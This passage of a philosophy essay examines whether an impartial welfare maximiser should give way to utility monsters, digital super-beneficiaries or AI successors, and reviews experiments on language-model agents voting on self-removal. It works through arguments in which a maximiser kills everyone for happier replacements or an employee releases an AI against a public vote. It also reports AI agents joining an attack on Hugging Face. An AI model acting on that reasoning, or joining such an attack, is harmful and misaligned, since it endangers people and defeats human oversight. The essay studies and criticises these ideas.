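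The doctor can decide without settling whether there is an impartial standpoint. She wants total welfare to be as high as possible, and if the administrator would raise it, she can reason directly from that motive to resigning. She therefore has a reason to go even on Williams's account. She would have that reason even if she wrongly believed that the administrator was incompetent, because sound deliberation would correct the mistake. The same reasoning applies when she would have to die. She is serving her own ground project, not deferring to the universe or to an ideal observer.

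Williams ended his essay by warning that people who hope to justify every aspect of humanity before a higher court will probably end in self-deception or self-hatred. That may be true of some people who try to be impartial and keep failing. But the doctor has no higher court in mind, and she gives her own welfare exactly as much weight as anyone else's, which doesn't seem like self-hatred.

Williams's account of reasons protects her from one kind of criticism. If no sound deliberation could lead her to value her own life for its own sake, or to care about humans as such, then on his account nobody can truthfully tell her that she has a reason to, though a friend who believes in external reasons can still say that she does. So an impartial maximiser with accurate beliefs would give itself up for a greater total whether or not external reasons exist, but their existence matters to whether it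 has the right aim and whether Boris ought to follow its example.

### How much being human counts

Most people care somewhat about strangers' welfare and much more about their families. If Williams is right, they also care about human beings as such, which gives them an internal reason to side with humans. But a racist may also have internal reasons, so people still need to ask whether they should keep a loyalty they have.

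Grau draws on the American philosopher Cora Diamond, who illustrates how deep our concern for human beings goes with the fact that we don't eat our dead. A corpse can't think or suffer, so if only such capacities mattered, there would be little objection to eating one. Grau also cites Elizabeth Anderson's observation that a child has a right to learn a language, but even the cleverest chimpanzee does not.

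McMahan admits that people who assess each creature by its own characteristics will find it hard to justify our treatment of the dead. But he asks whether this should make us doubt their theory or the practice. Relatives are distressed because they already think it would be wrong to eat their mother, so a utilitarian who defended the custom of not eating the dead as a way to spare them distress would reverse the explanation, much as counting Jim's nightmares did. McMahan's question is harder to answer. Even people who would never question the custom might forgive starving castaways for breaking it, so a concern can be very deep and still give way when lives are at stake.

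Patrone defends Williams by asking which concepts we should use. In debates about genetic modification, she says, some philosophers rely on rights, duties, benefits and harms, while others also ask what it means to be human. She wants to show how rich the second approach is, and concludes that there is nothing obviously wrong with being a speciesist. But a prejudice rarely seems obviously wrong to people who share it. A richer set of concepts also doesn't settle what we should do when loyalty to humans conflicts with the welfare of others. Grau leaves this open too, saying he won't try to decide when being human should count or for how much.

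Pugh and colleagues' companion paper, *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, contrasts Williams's partiality, which doesn't rest on any value in belonging to the group, with accounts that require such a value. The philosopher Thomas Hurka proposed one such account, in which partiality depends on both the good a relationship has produced and the history its members share. On his view, a former SS soldier has no good reason to favour his old comrades, because what they did together was evil. Nor does a man have reason to favour an exact replica of his wife, who has all her good qualities but shares no past with him.

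Pugh and colleagues suggest that human beings share a history of the right kind, in which their species developed the capacities that distinguish them from other animals. They test the idea with two versions of Williams's burning building. In the first, you can save either a permanently unconscious human or a benevolent alien with all the capacities of a person. They think you must save the alien. In the second, the human is a person too, and they find it plausible that you may save the human. So being human matters, but only after you have met your more stringent duties to persons of every species. If there were two aliens in one room and one human in the other, you would presumably have to save the aliens.

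This is more precise than anything Williams offered, but humans as a whole share little history. A woman in Lima and a man in Oslo may have only distant ancestors and a few inventions in common. An alien brought up in Oslo would share more of the man's culture than she does. Human history also includes slavery and genocide, which makes it awkward to rely on the good that humans have produced together. Pugh and colleagues worry that their proposal may be speciesism under another name. They also report that John Cottingham and Samuel Scheffler, whose work on partiality they discuss, doubt that partiality to humanity makes sense on such accounts.

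A tie-breaker would give humans very little protection from aliens who could do much more good without them. A rule against killing innocents of any species would protect humans better, but a strict impartial maximiser accepts neither the rule nor the tie-breaker. If the human and the alien in the second fire had equally good lives ahead of them and would do equal good for others, the maximiser could toss a coin to decide which to save, even if it was one of the two.

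## Utility monsters and replacement populations

The maximiser in that fire can toss a coin only because the human and the alien have equally good lives ahead of them. If the alien would enjoy a hundred times as much welfare, the maximiser should save the alien, even if the maximiser is the human. This alien has a claim because of the welfare it would enjoy itself, unlike the better administrator, whose claim to the doctor's job came from what he would do for other people.

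In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined *utility monsters*, which gain enormously more welfare from other people's sacrifices than those people lose by making them. He thought that such beings embarrass utilitarians, because utilitarianism then seems to require "that we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw" (quoted in Shulman and Bostrom, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, 2020).

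### Dividing the resources

Suppose a maximiser has 100 units of resources to share between humans and a rival. From $x$ units of resources, humans get $10\ln(1+x)$ units of welfare, so the first unit brings them about 7 and the fiftieth only 0.2. The rival gets 2 units of welfare from every unit of resources, however many it already has. The total is

$$W(x) = 10\ln(1+x) + 2(100-x).$$

It is highest where a little more would do the same good on either side, so that

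$$\frac{10}{1+x} = 2, \quad \text{which gives} \quad x = 4.$$

Humans keep 4 units and have a welfare of about 16, compared with 46 if they kept everything. The rival takes 96 units and has a welfare of 192. Total welfare is 208, compared with about 139 for an equal split.

If the rival gets $k$ units of welfare per unit of resources, humans keep $10/k - 1$, and nothing once $k$ reaches 10.

| Welfare the rival gets per unit | Units humans keep | Human welfare |
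|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 | 30 |
| 1 | 9 | 23 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 or more | 0 | 0 |

The rival can take most of the resources without feeling anything extraordinary. Even if it gains only half a unit of welfare from each one, it takes 81 of the 100, because its gain never diminishes as it gets more.

Doubt about whether the rival feels anything gives humans only limited protection. Suppose the rival would get 20 units of welfare from each unit of resources if it has welfare, and the maximiser is 10% confident that it does. The expected gain is 2 per unit, so humans again keep only 4. At 50% confidence, the expected gain is 10 per unit and humans keep nothing.

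The maximiser could itself be the utility monster. If its own welfare rises by 2 with every unit, then by the same calculation it should take 96 of the 100 for itself. It would be acting impartially, and would hand them all over to a being that gained 3 from each, though its behaviour would look very much like greed to the humans left with 4 units. An artificial maximiser that could redesign itself to enjoy more would also have a reason to do so, unless it could create new minds that enjoyed more while using fewer resources.

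### How digital minds could enjoy more

Derek Parfit found it difficult to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human life. But he pointed out that a large enough population, which is easier to imagine, would raise the same problem. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could exceed us both in how much each life is worth living and in number. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare a *super-beneficiary*, because they consider "utility monster" pejorative and potentially offensive. They list nine ways in which digital minds might be super-beneficiaries.

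Computers can copy software in moments, so a few digital minds could become billions as fast as people could build the hardware. Each might also use fewer resources than a human, who needs food, housing and medicine. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. Computer chips also run at millions of times the rate at which neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year.

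Digital minds might also experience more pleasure than humans do. People enjoy eating less once they are full, and they get bored of most other pleasures, but digital minds could be designed without these limits. More speculatively, engineers might create pleasures stronger than any human has felt. Evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, because a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing within moments, while no single meal improves those chances nearly as much. Engineers would not have to give digital minds the same imbalance.

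If welfare consists in getting what one wants, a designer could create a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars and satisfy it with almost no resources. Some preference theorists don't count such silly wants, but the designer could instead make the mind want love, knowledge and achievement, and supply them in virtual reality. Making a mind that wants things more strongly than humans do is harder, because philosophers have no agreed scale for comparing the strength of two beings' wants. On objective theories of welfare, digital minds might maintain more and deeper friendships than we can, and pursue long projects without getting discouraged.

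The last of the nine ways concerns the size of minds. If bigger minds need more resources per unit of welfare, a fixed supply of resources produces the most welfare by supporting vast numbers of tiny minds. If they need less, it produces the most by supporting a few giant ones. Human-sized minds would be best only by coincidence. Much of the human brain processes fine visual detail, yet blind people seem to be no less aware than anyone else.

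All this assumes that digital minds can have welfare. Shulman and Bostrom think the variety of the nine routes makes it fairly likely that at least one would work with mature technology. But several of the routes rely on the same assumptions about machine minds, so their chances of working aren't independent.

The problem remains if we reject utilitarianism, because it can arise without anyone calculating total welfare or violating anyone's rights. Suppose a state divides 1,000 units of income equally among fifty people, who need 10 each to live, so each gets 20. Then 950 digital minds, which need only 0.1 each, become citizens. Everyone now gets 1 unit, which is ten times what a digital mind needs but a tenth of what a human needs. The digital minds could also outvote the humans by nineteen to one. To keep the humans alive, the state must either treat its citizens unequally or limit how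 fast some of them reproduce.

### Leaving humans a share

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the resources of a very rich future: everything to humans, everything to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. By total utilitarian standards, the third is about 99.99% as good as the second. They suggest that from an ordinary human perspective it may also be more than 90% as good as the first, since digital minds would make the future so much richer. They therefore find it attractive to make the compromise more likely and both extremes less likely.

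Their figure of 90% depends on how quickly human welfare levels off. Suppose the 100 units grow a millionfold, to 100 million. A 0.01% share would give humans 10,000 units and, by the earlier formula, a welfare of about 92. That is twice what they would get from all 100 units today, but half of the 184 they could get from the whole 100 million. If human welfare could never rise above 100, however, 10,000 units might already bring them close to the maximum. That assumption isn't absurd, because it's hard to say how people would use the resources of a second galaxy.

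A strict maximiser would still prefer not to leave humans their 0.01%, since a ten-thousandth of an astronomical amount of welfare is a lot. But it would accept the compromise if trying to take everything had more than a one in 10,000 chance of leaving it with nothing. Shulman and Bostrom also recommend the compromise as a hedge against being wrong about morality.

The bargain would be harder to keep once humans were a tiny minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the bargain. They compare protecting humans to the support societies give other groups with expensive needs, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. But they wonder whether engineering minds to consent would be wrong, as many people would think it wrong to engineer children who were certain to respect their parents' property.

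### Higher moral status

A being could also have a stronger claim than ours because its welfare *counts* for more. Suppose a human and an enhanced being each have a toothache that lowers their welfare by 5 units, and a dentist has time to treat only one. If only welfare matters, she can toss a coin. The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks that the weight of an interest also depends on the moral status of whoever has it. On his view, if the enhanced being has three times the human's status, its toothache counts as 15 units and the dentist should treat the enhanced being. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with superhuman status a *super-patient*.

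An impartial maximiser ignores moral status, so it would give way to a super-beneficiary but not to a super-patient with an ordinary toothache. Some philosophers think we should ignore status in all such cases. They say we should save a human before a dog because the human has more at stake, and that we don't need to assume humans have higher status.

Others connect status with immunity to harm. Many people think it permissible to kill a mouse to save a child, but not to kill one child to save another. If enhanced beings stood as far above us in moral status as we stand above mice, it might be permissible to kill us to save them. The philosopher Allen Buchanan questioned whether enhancement could produce beings of higher status than persons and whether they would make the rest of us worse off. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, thinks Buchanan's answer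 fails and argues instead that ordinary humans might lose some of their immunity without the overall distribution of immunity among beings getting worse.

Nicholas Agar argued that it would be wrong to create such beings, because their needs would take precedence over ours and we can avoid creating those needs by not creating the beings. Replying to Agar in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) is sympathetic to the idea that beings of higher status are possible but disputes that it would be wrong to create them.

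The impartial maximiser would agree with Douglas that harms to ordinary humans can be outweighed, but for a simpler reason. It gives nobody immunity from harm, whatever their status, so ordinary humans have no immunity to lose. If every person had a right not to be killed, however, a super-beneficiary might have a claim to more of the electricity but not to anyone's life.

### Killing everyone and starting again

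A utility monster takes what other people need. Simon Knutsson's *The world destruction argument* (2019) instead describes two cases in which someone kills the whole population and replaces it with a slightly happier one. In *Suboptimal Earth*, the agent can replace all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth, with genetically modified animals, brains in vats or sentient machines. In *Suboptimal Paradise*, the people the agent kills live in a paradise without suffering. Suppose there are eight billion of them, each with 100 units of welfare ahead, and their replacements would have 801 billion units in total, compared with 800 billion. A strict maximiser would have to kill everyone to increase total welfare by 0.125%.

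Knutsson uses these cases to defend negative utilitarians, who count only suffering. Critics often object that negative utilitarians would have to destroy the world if they could do it painlessly. He answers that ordinary utilitarians would have to kill everyone in cases that are at least as bad. He also thinks that killing to prevent something terrible, as when a police officer shoots someone who is about to murder bystanders, is generally easier to justify than killing to bring happier beings into existence. That seems right, but it won't reassure people who want humanity to survive, because negative utilitarians still have to accept the destruction of the world.

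Many utilitarians would answer that killing everyone would never be the best option in practice. People known to be open to it would have few friends and many enemies, so they would have strong reasons to compromise with other moral views, and perhaps to make binding commitments in advance. The attempt could also go wrong and leave behind machines that suffer on a vast scale. If similar agents exist elsewhere in the universe, one agent's decision to kill may be evidence that others will do things it would hate.

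These reasons are good ones for almost anyone alive today, but weaker for a future ruler with no serious opponents and well-tested machines. Knutsson suggests that killing everyone could become the best option for such a person. Killing everyone in paradise also seems wrong even if the plan is certain to work, and practical obstacles can't explain why.

A utilitarian might reply that good people should be unable to carry out such a killing, just as Juan doesn't weigh his wife against a well. Knutsson points out that the killing would still be right by the theory's own standard. The best character to have also varies from person to person, so it might be best for at least one president or dictator to be willing to kill everyone in special circumstances. And a utilitarian who calculates carefully only when the stakes are high would surely do so here.

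On *person-affecting* views, an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. Killing everyone in paradise is terrible for the people in it, while their replacements would not have been worse off if they had never existed. The killing therefore harms billions and benefits no one. This answer is much more direct, but it has a serious drawback. Almost any large policy changes who meets whom, and so which children are born. If we ruin the climate, the people of 2200 may owe their existence to the policies that ruined it. A strict person-affecting view then implies that we have not made them worse off, as long as their lives are worth living.

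The view also stops protecting humans once the happier beings exist. Suppose engineers create some super-beneficiaries using spare resources, without harming anyone. The newcomers can now gain and lose welfare too, so a utilitarian who counts everyone alive will have to give them resources at our expense. Anyone who foresees this has a person-affecting reason not to create them, but if someone creates them carelessly, everyone could then be committed to making that sacrifice.

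Some utilitarians welcome replacement. Knutsson translates a passage by the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who thinks it is good that individuals die and "step down in favour of new generations". If we could replace humans with wiser and more peaceful beings who loved life more, Tännsjö thinks we should step down for them too. He imagines a starry sky in which every light is a blissful robot. But as far as Knutsson knows, Tännsjö hasn't defended *killing* everyone to make room, and may have in mind something gradual and peaceful.

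### Making way and clearing the way

Stepping down is very different from removing other people. Suppose nearly everybody became a total utilitarian, and someone then invented a way to replace humans with happier beings. If the utilitarians all decided to have no more children and leave the Earth to these successors, we might think them mistaken, or admire them, but it would be hard to say whom they had wronged. If one of them instead poisoned the water supply, most people would call it mass murder, even though the same successors would inherit the Earth.

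This difference matters to an impartial maximiser only if it affects welfare. Suppose the humans now alive would take sixty years to die out and would enjoy 240 billion units of welfare over that time. If their successors would produce 3 billion units a year in their place, waiting would forgo 180 billion units, so the maximiser would let the humans live out their lives. At 10 billion a year, waiting would forgo 600 billion, so it would kill everyone at once. It would prefer that people volunteer, because that would cause less grief and resistance, but it would kill them without their consent if necessary.

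So a willingness to sacrifice oneself does not show restraint towards other people. Someone who isn't a strict maximiser can hold that people may sacrifice their own lives but not anyone else's, and so can admire the volunteers and condemn the poisoner. Singer, who said he would side with wiser aliens if they had good reason to remove us, does not rely on that distinction.

### Counting groups

*Prioritarians* add up welfare differently, giving extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, but this doesn't protect humans from replacement. If ten blissful beings can live on what one happy human uses, replacing the human with them raises the prioritarian total too, and repeating the swap often enough would leave no humans.

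*Group prioritarianism* gives the extra weight to groups. Let $x_h$ and $x_s$ be the percentages of resources that go to humans and super-beneficiaries, and let $w_h$ and $w_s$ be the total welfare that each group gets from its share. The value of the outcome is

$$O = g\big(w_h(x_h)\big) + g\big(w_s(x_s)\big),$$

where $g$ rises ever more slowly as a group's welfare grows. Once the super-beneficiaries as a group are very well off, a little more welfare for humans can be worth more than a lot more for them.

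The result depends heavily on $g$, which the theory leaves unspecified. If $g$ is the square root and super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient as humans at turning resources into welfare, humans should get about 0.1% of the resources. If super-beneficiaries are 10,000 times as efficient, humans should get 0.01%, the same share as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. But if $g$ is the natural logarithm, humans should get half of the resources, however efficient super-beneficiaries are.

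A more serious problem is how to decide what counts as a group. If the super-beneficiaries formed ten groups of their own, the logarithmic version would cut the human share from a half to an eleventh. If every individual were a separate group, the theory would become ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belonged to one group, all the resources would go to the super-beneficiaries. A defender can say that a group matters if belonging to it explains large differences in welfare, and that we should test any such rule against our judgements about who ought to get what. But a theory tested that way is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already think that humans should get a share.

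Group prioritarianism can also favour the wrong group. If there are a few extremely happy aristocrats and a vast number of poor people whose lives are barely worth living, the poor may have more total welfare simply because there are so many of them. Group prioritarians may then have to create one more moderately happy aristocrat instead of doubling the welfare of everybody else.

### Weighting by connection

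Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, gives up impartiality. On his theory, an agent should care about each being's welfare in proportion to how much of the agent's own identity that being carries, which includes shared memories, relationships and values. If $w(i)$ is the welfare of being $i$ and $c_u(i)$ is its connectedness to the agent's identity $u$, the agent should maximise

$$S_u = \sum_i c_u(i)\, w(i).$$

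An egoist sets connectedness to 1 for itself and 0 for everyone else. A utilitarian sets it to 1 for every sentient being, and an AI that did so would be "perfectly willing to be replaced" by any system that produced slightly more welfare. Hendrycks thinks the right weights lie between these extremes. He would let a parent save her own child from a fire before two strangers, because the child shares so much of her life.

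Hendrycks's main example is a mayor of Chicago who could sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for a utility monster. A utilitarian mayor would sell if the monster's bliss exceeded what the residents lost. He thinks this would betray the community the mayor serves, because the monster has no part in the city's shared life.

The theory deals better with large populations than with a single monster. Hendrycks divides the credit for each piece of a shared identity among all the beings who carry it, so a trillion near-identical AIs with dull lives don't add up to an enormous claim. But dividing the credit doesn't limit how much welfare one being can have. Suppose the parks are worth 1,000 units of welfare to residents whose connectedness to the city is 0.01, for a weighted total of 10. A monster with a connectedness of 0.00001 and ten million units of welfare has a weighted total of 100,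 so the theory implies that the mayor should sell. He could refuse if the monster's connectedness were zero, but Hendrycks says that strangers still count a little, and it's unclear why a monster that can suffer should count for less than any stranger.

Eigenism also doesn't protect humans *as humans*. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if we may favour those closely integrated into our communities, we may have to favour digital minds too, because an AI assistant or administrator could be closer to us than a person on the other side of the world. Hendrycks accepts that AIs can become members of a community, but doesn't want to give them much autonomy until they do.

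Hendrycks hopes that AIs will protect the people they share a history with, but a powerful AI with no such ties could follow his theory perfectly and care almost nothing about us. He recognises the danger and argues for personal AIs with private memories. Human safety would then depend on people's relationships with their machines. A utilitarian AI would replace us with happier beings, but until then it would give full weight to the welfare of people who have no such relationships.

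### The dispute over AI succession

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) recommends Eigenism as an alternative to utilitarianism, which it considers a danger to humanity. According to the essay, many people who build AI are total utilitarians or close to it. If AIs can be sentient and get more welfare per watt than we do, total utilitarians should want them to replace us. The essay calls this view *successionism* and distinguishes it from the accelerationist version, which holds that AIs should inherit the world because they are more intelligent.

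The essay's concern is that a utilitarian might gamble with human survival. Suppose the public votes to keep humans in control of AI, and a utilitarian employee thinks this would deprive future AIs of an astronomical amount of welfare. She might release an AI that could take over, and accept some risk of human extinction. The essay doesn't claim that the people it discusses want humans to die out, and it allows that perhaps none of those it names would endorse that.

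A strict maximiser might well take that gamble. Suppose a future under human control is worth 1,000 units of welfare and one under AIs that spread welfare is worth a million. If a bad AI would leave the universe empty, she should release the AI if she is more than 0.1% confident that it is good. But if a bad AI would fill the universe with a million units of suffering, she needs to be just over 50% confident.

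The evidence that such people run AI companies is thinner. An essay in AI Frontiers cites a single estimate, by the researcher Andrew Critch, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. The essay also describes links between effective altruism and senior staff at several companies, above all Anthropic. But people can belong to a movement without accepting the most extreme conclusion it could lead to. For example, MacAskill, who helped to found effective altruism, told Cowen that he would favour humans over aliens to some extent.

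AI Frontiers describes Shulman and Bostrom as philosophers who seem comfortable with surrendering the future to AIs. It correctly quotes their claim that total welfare would be much greater in a world of super-beneficiaries than in one with "life as we know it". In their paper, this claim is only about where welfare would be highest, and they follow it with a proposal for sharing the world with humans. They present the conclusion that we ought to let humanity perish if it is no longer useful as an implication of "a simple utilitarian perspective", then discuss views that reject it. They also warn in the abstract that a naive way of respecting digital minds' interests could be disastrous for humanity.

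The essay acknowledges the compromise but says it would leave humans in "a terrarium". Shulman and Bostrom, however, expect 0.01% of the future's resources to make humans far richer than they are now. The essay's stronger objections are that the proposal leaves most of the universe to AIs, and that nobody may be able to guarantee humans their share. It also predicts that utilitarians who had to choose would almost certainly choose the AIs. Shulman, at least, has said that he isn't a utilitarian, partly because he rejects feeding everyone alive to utility monsters for a trivial proportional gain.

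AI Frontiers proposes that the US government block the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies once AI research needs fewer people. This would penalise people for holding a moral theory, though most of them would never act on it in the way the proposal is meant to prevent. A rule against releasing powerful AI without authority would apply to utilitarians, accelerationists and careless engineers alike.

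Some critics draw the opposite lesson from the same theory. The usual argument for delaying AI is that an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all the value of the future, while a delay would lose only a little of it, so a delay is worthwhile if it makes such a catastrophe even slightly less likely. This reasoning works for an asteroid that would end civilisation for good. But if AIs killed us and went on to build a flourishing civilisation of their own, most of the future's value might survive. The critics argue that anyone who still considers this as bad as the asteroid is assuming that the future has to be human.

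The critics agree that extinction would be terrible for everyone alive when it happened. But they think that if we care about people alive now, we should also count those who will die during a delay because AI hasn't yet helped find cures for their diseases.

Supporters of delay can reply that AIs may not be conscious, or may want things that have little to do with anyone's welfare. The critics accept that these possibilities could justify a delay, but say that people seldom argue for them in detail. They think we should suspend judgement because, as far as we know, an AI civilisation could just as easily be better than ours as worse.

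Even if that's right, an impartial agent can have a reason to wait. Suppose a human future is worth 100 units, and an AI future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 200. If the agent has to choose now, it expects 100 either way. If it could first learn what the AI future would be worth, it could choose the AIs in the good case and the humans in the bad one, for an expected total of 150. It should therefore accept a delay that loses up to 50 units, including the welfare of people who die waiting for a cure, even though it has no preference for humans. But if the agent learned that the AI future would be worth 200, it would want the AIs to replace us.

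## What language-model agents do when asked to sacrifice themselves

Nobody has shown that any existing AI system is an impartial maximiser. Experiments can show how language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, respond when their own continuation conflicts with the good of others. Like surveys of human beings, these experiments can't show whether an agent ought to give itself up. But the choices of an agent that cared equally about everyone would follow a recognisable pattern, and we can check how closely the models' choices match it.

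### A lake that feeds four

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, had five AI agents share a simulated lake for up to twelve rounds. Each agent needs 7 fish a round, and drops out for good if its catch and savings fall short. The fish left in the lake then double, up to the lake's capacity. After fishing, the agents talk and may propose laws written as short computer programs. A checker tests each law on a copy of the game, the agents vote, and a law that wins a majority stays in force. Laws can cap catches, move savings between agents or remove a member, including one of the voters.

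In the easiest version, the lake yields 50 fish a round, and five agents need 35. In a harder one, the yield shrinks, and all five can survive only by saving the early surplus. In the version Rehm calls fatal, the yield shrinks to 28, enough to feed four. Rehm tested eight models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, two sizes of Qwen 3.5, and Mistral Small 4 and Large 3. Each model played every version five times with the power to make laws and five times without, so each version had 40 runs with that power and 40 without.

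Lawmaking seemed to help when fish were plentiful. The share of runs that lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75%, though the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In the fatal version, the share rose only from zero to 2.5% (one run in 40). The agents often proposed removing some of their number as a remedy, but when they voted on 118 laws whose previews named who would be removed, they passed only two. Agents whom such a law would remove voted for it 6% of the time, and agents it would spare voted for it only 18% of the time.

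One of the two laws that passed removed four agents at once, including its author. It passed by three votes to two in a game played by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only run in which nobody starved. All three votes in favour came from agents the law removed, so the one agent who stayed must have voted against it.

When Rehm gave the community 100 units of savings at the start, 11 of the 40 fatal runs succeeded, ten of them with all five agents still in the game. Proposals to remove anyone also became rare. An impartial maximiser would likewise prefer sharing savings to losing a member.

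### Alex and Blair

An agent in a live game might vote no because it distrusts the law's author or hopes somebody else will go. Rehm therefore gave the models a single ballot outside the game as well. In the prompt, the model is Alex, one of the five agents, and Casey has proposed a law permanently removing either Alex or Blair, each named on half the ballots. The model has to vote, say whether it sees any ethical concern, and explain its reasons in a sentence or two. Rehm varied how scarce the fish were and put one of eleven notes, or none, before the prompt. With eight models, two reasoning settings and five repeats, this made 5,760 ballots.

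An impartial maximiser would vote no when the lake can feed five, because removing anyone would only do harm. Under fatal scarcity it would vote yes, and it would have to do so before anyone starves. If all five eat in the first round, 21 of the 56 fish remain and double to 42. A stock of 42 can support a catch of only 21 a round, which feeds three, so waiting one round means removing one more agent. If Alex and Blair have equally good lives ahead of them, the maximiser would vote the same way whichever of them is removed.

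Without a note, the models accepted Alex's removal on 4% of ballots when fish were plentiful, 8% in the middle case and 34% under fatal scarcity. Their votes depended partly on whether the sacrifice would save anyone, but they weren't impartial, because over all three levels of scarcity the models approved Blair's removal more than three times as often as Alex's.

| Note before the prompt | Approve removing Blair | Approve removing Alex (the voter) | Approve removing Alex under fatal scarcity |
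|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 15% | 34% |
| Communal duty | 56% | 51% | 91% |
| Communal duty, and the removed agent dies | 50% | 32% | 74% |
| Self-interest | 63% | 1% | 2.5% |
| Self-interest, and leaving is harmless | 62% | 12.5% | 31% |
| The removed agent dies | 40% | 8% | 22.5% |
| Removal requires due process | 22.5% | 5% | 14% |

Under fatal scarcity, Alex volunteered on 73 of 80 ballots with the communal note and on two of 80 with the self-interested one. Each note is several sentences long, although Rehm's abstract attributes the difference to a single sentence. The communal note praises cooperation and promises that sacrifice "will be rewarded at the end of the game through communal survival", so Rehm treats its effect as an upper bound on the effect of framing. The self-interested note warns the agent against laws that would remove it and tells it to put its own survival above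 "any collective claim about the greater good".

The communal note raised the models' willingness to remove themselves by 36 percentage points and their willingness to remove Blair by only 6. This left the two rates almost equal, as they would be for an impartial agent. The self-interest note raised approval of Blair's removal by 13 points and cut approval of Alex's by 14. The models also seem to have inferred what each role required. Under fatal scarcity, a self-interested Alex was much more willing to be removed when told that removed agents take up another profession, while most communal Alexes volunteered even when told they would die.

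Other results are harder to explain by concern for welfare. Telling the models that Blair would die cut approval of Blair's removal by 10 points. Telling them that removal required a documented violation and a prior warning, neither of which the ballot mentioned, cut it by 28 points, so the models may just have been following a rule. They reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots whichever note they read, so noticing an ethical problem did little to determine how they voted.

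Voting yes also did the models no harm outside the prompt. Alex is a character in a fishery, and the model playing Alex keeps running whichever way it votes and may have no welfare to sacrifice.

### Giving things up for other models

Models also make smaller sacrifices for one another during ordinary work. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) measured how often one model acts as though another's welfare mattered in itself. They tested five models: Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three researchers have ties to Anthropic, which makes Claude.

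Each model worked in seven settings alongside a second model that it could help or harm. In one, the model's jobs fill a shared server until its deadline, and a newcomer can't run anything unless the model gives up places in the queue. In another, it manages a subagent whose code attracts abusive comments. In a third, it comes across a peer struggling with a mathematical proof, and in a fourth, a user asks it to build an experiment that might distress the model under study. None of these settings requires a model to give up its existence.

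Averaged over the settings, Opus 4.8 acted in a way that counted as regard for the other model 38% of the time, compared with 27% to 32% for the rest. The averages hide large differences. Grok almost never comforted anyone, but it was the most willing to give up its places in the queue, which is closer to a sacrifice than comforting is.

Some of what influenced Claude would also influence an impartial agent. It was far more likely to drop its own task for a peer that expressed great distress. When it monitored conversations, it always stepped in to protect an agent from abuse if this left fewer than three other conversations unchecked, and did so less often as that number rose. (This was true of three of the six conversations; in the other three, the cost made no difference.)

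Claude also made some other distinctions that an impartial agent would not. When it had resources to share, it gave them 51% of the time to GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8, but only 15% of the time to Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. A false label doesn't change how much the recipient would gain. Claude usually said that it helped supposed Claudes because this was efficient, and that it refused the others to focus on its own task. In a similar setting, how much it gave depended on its job description. It gave as much as it could when the prompt made it a steward responsible for every agent's results, and next to nothing when the prompt made it responsible for its own service.

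Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, says Claude should "maintain the core values and judgment that guide its interactions with humans" when it deals with other AI systems. Favouring a system because of its label fits badly with that. But the passage is about how Claude should treat other systems, and it doesn't settle whether Claude should let one replace it.

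Cassel and colleagues don't claim that concern for welfare caused any of this behaviour. A model might be helpful out of habit, avoid anything that resembles harm, or copy human manners. They also had to assume that kindness and finished work are good for a model, though nobody knows whether they are. The models may also have picked up signs that they were being tested, though fewer than 1% of transcripts contained any mention of this.

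### Giving up a score for the swarm

In 2026, roughly 700 AI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cassel and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found that some agents had given up their own task scores to test techniques for the others. Christopher King argued in *Self-sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational* (2026) that these sacrifices needn't have been altruistic, because selfish agents could have had reason to do the same.

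Suppose ten agents each have a 40% chance of passing a test. If one of them, picked at random, gives up its chance by trying something risky, the other nine learn enough to pass 60% of the time. Agreeing to this random draw raises each agent's chance from 40% to $0.9 \times 60\% = 54\%$, so even a selfish agent would agree. King concluded that it is rational to act as though one had agreed, even if no draw took place.

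The difficulty comes after the draw, when the unlucky agent has to give up its 40% chance. Commenters pointed out that the agents had no way to commit themselves beforehand and no reason to expect another round. King answered that training could commit them. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, so it might favour agents that sacrifice themselves for others with the same habit. But a commenter called jessicata objected that many forms of reinforcement learning produce agents that choose whatever will cause the best result for themselves in their current situation, and such an agent would keep its 40%. King accepted this, called the sacrifices "a bit mysterious", and withdrew his claim that decision theory straightforwardly predicted them.

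His warning about altruism still holds, because we can't infer from the sacrifice what kind of agent made it. An agent that cared equally about all ten scores would sacrifice its own even after the draw, since nine gains of 20 points outweigh a loss of 40. A selfish agent that kept to King's imaginary bargain would do the same. One commenter thought that the agents had already spoiled their own chances and had nothing to lose. Another suggested that they may have identified with the whole swarm, which would make helping others harder to distinguish from helping themselves. In *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize from multiagent RL*, the LessWrong user dactyl (2026) proposed that they had learned to do this while training alongside other agents, though a reader doubted that companies usually train models that way.

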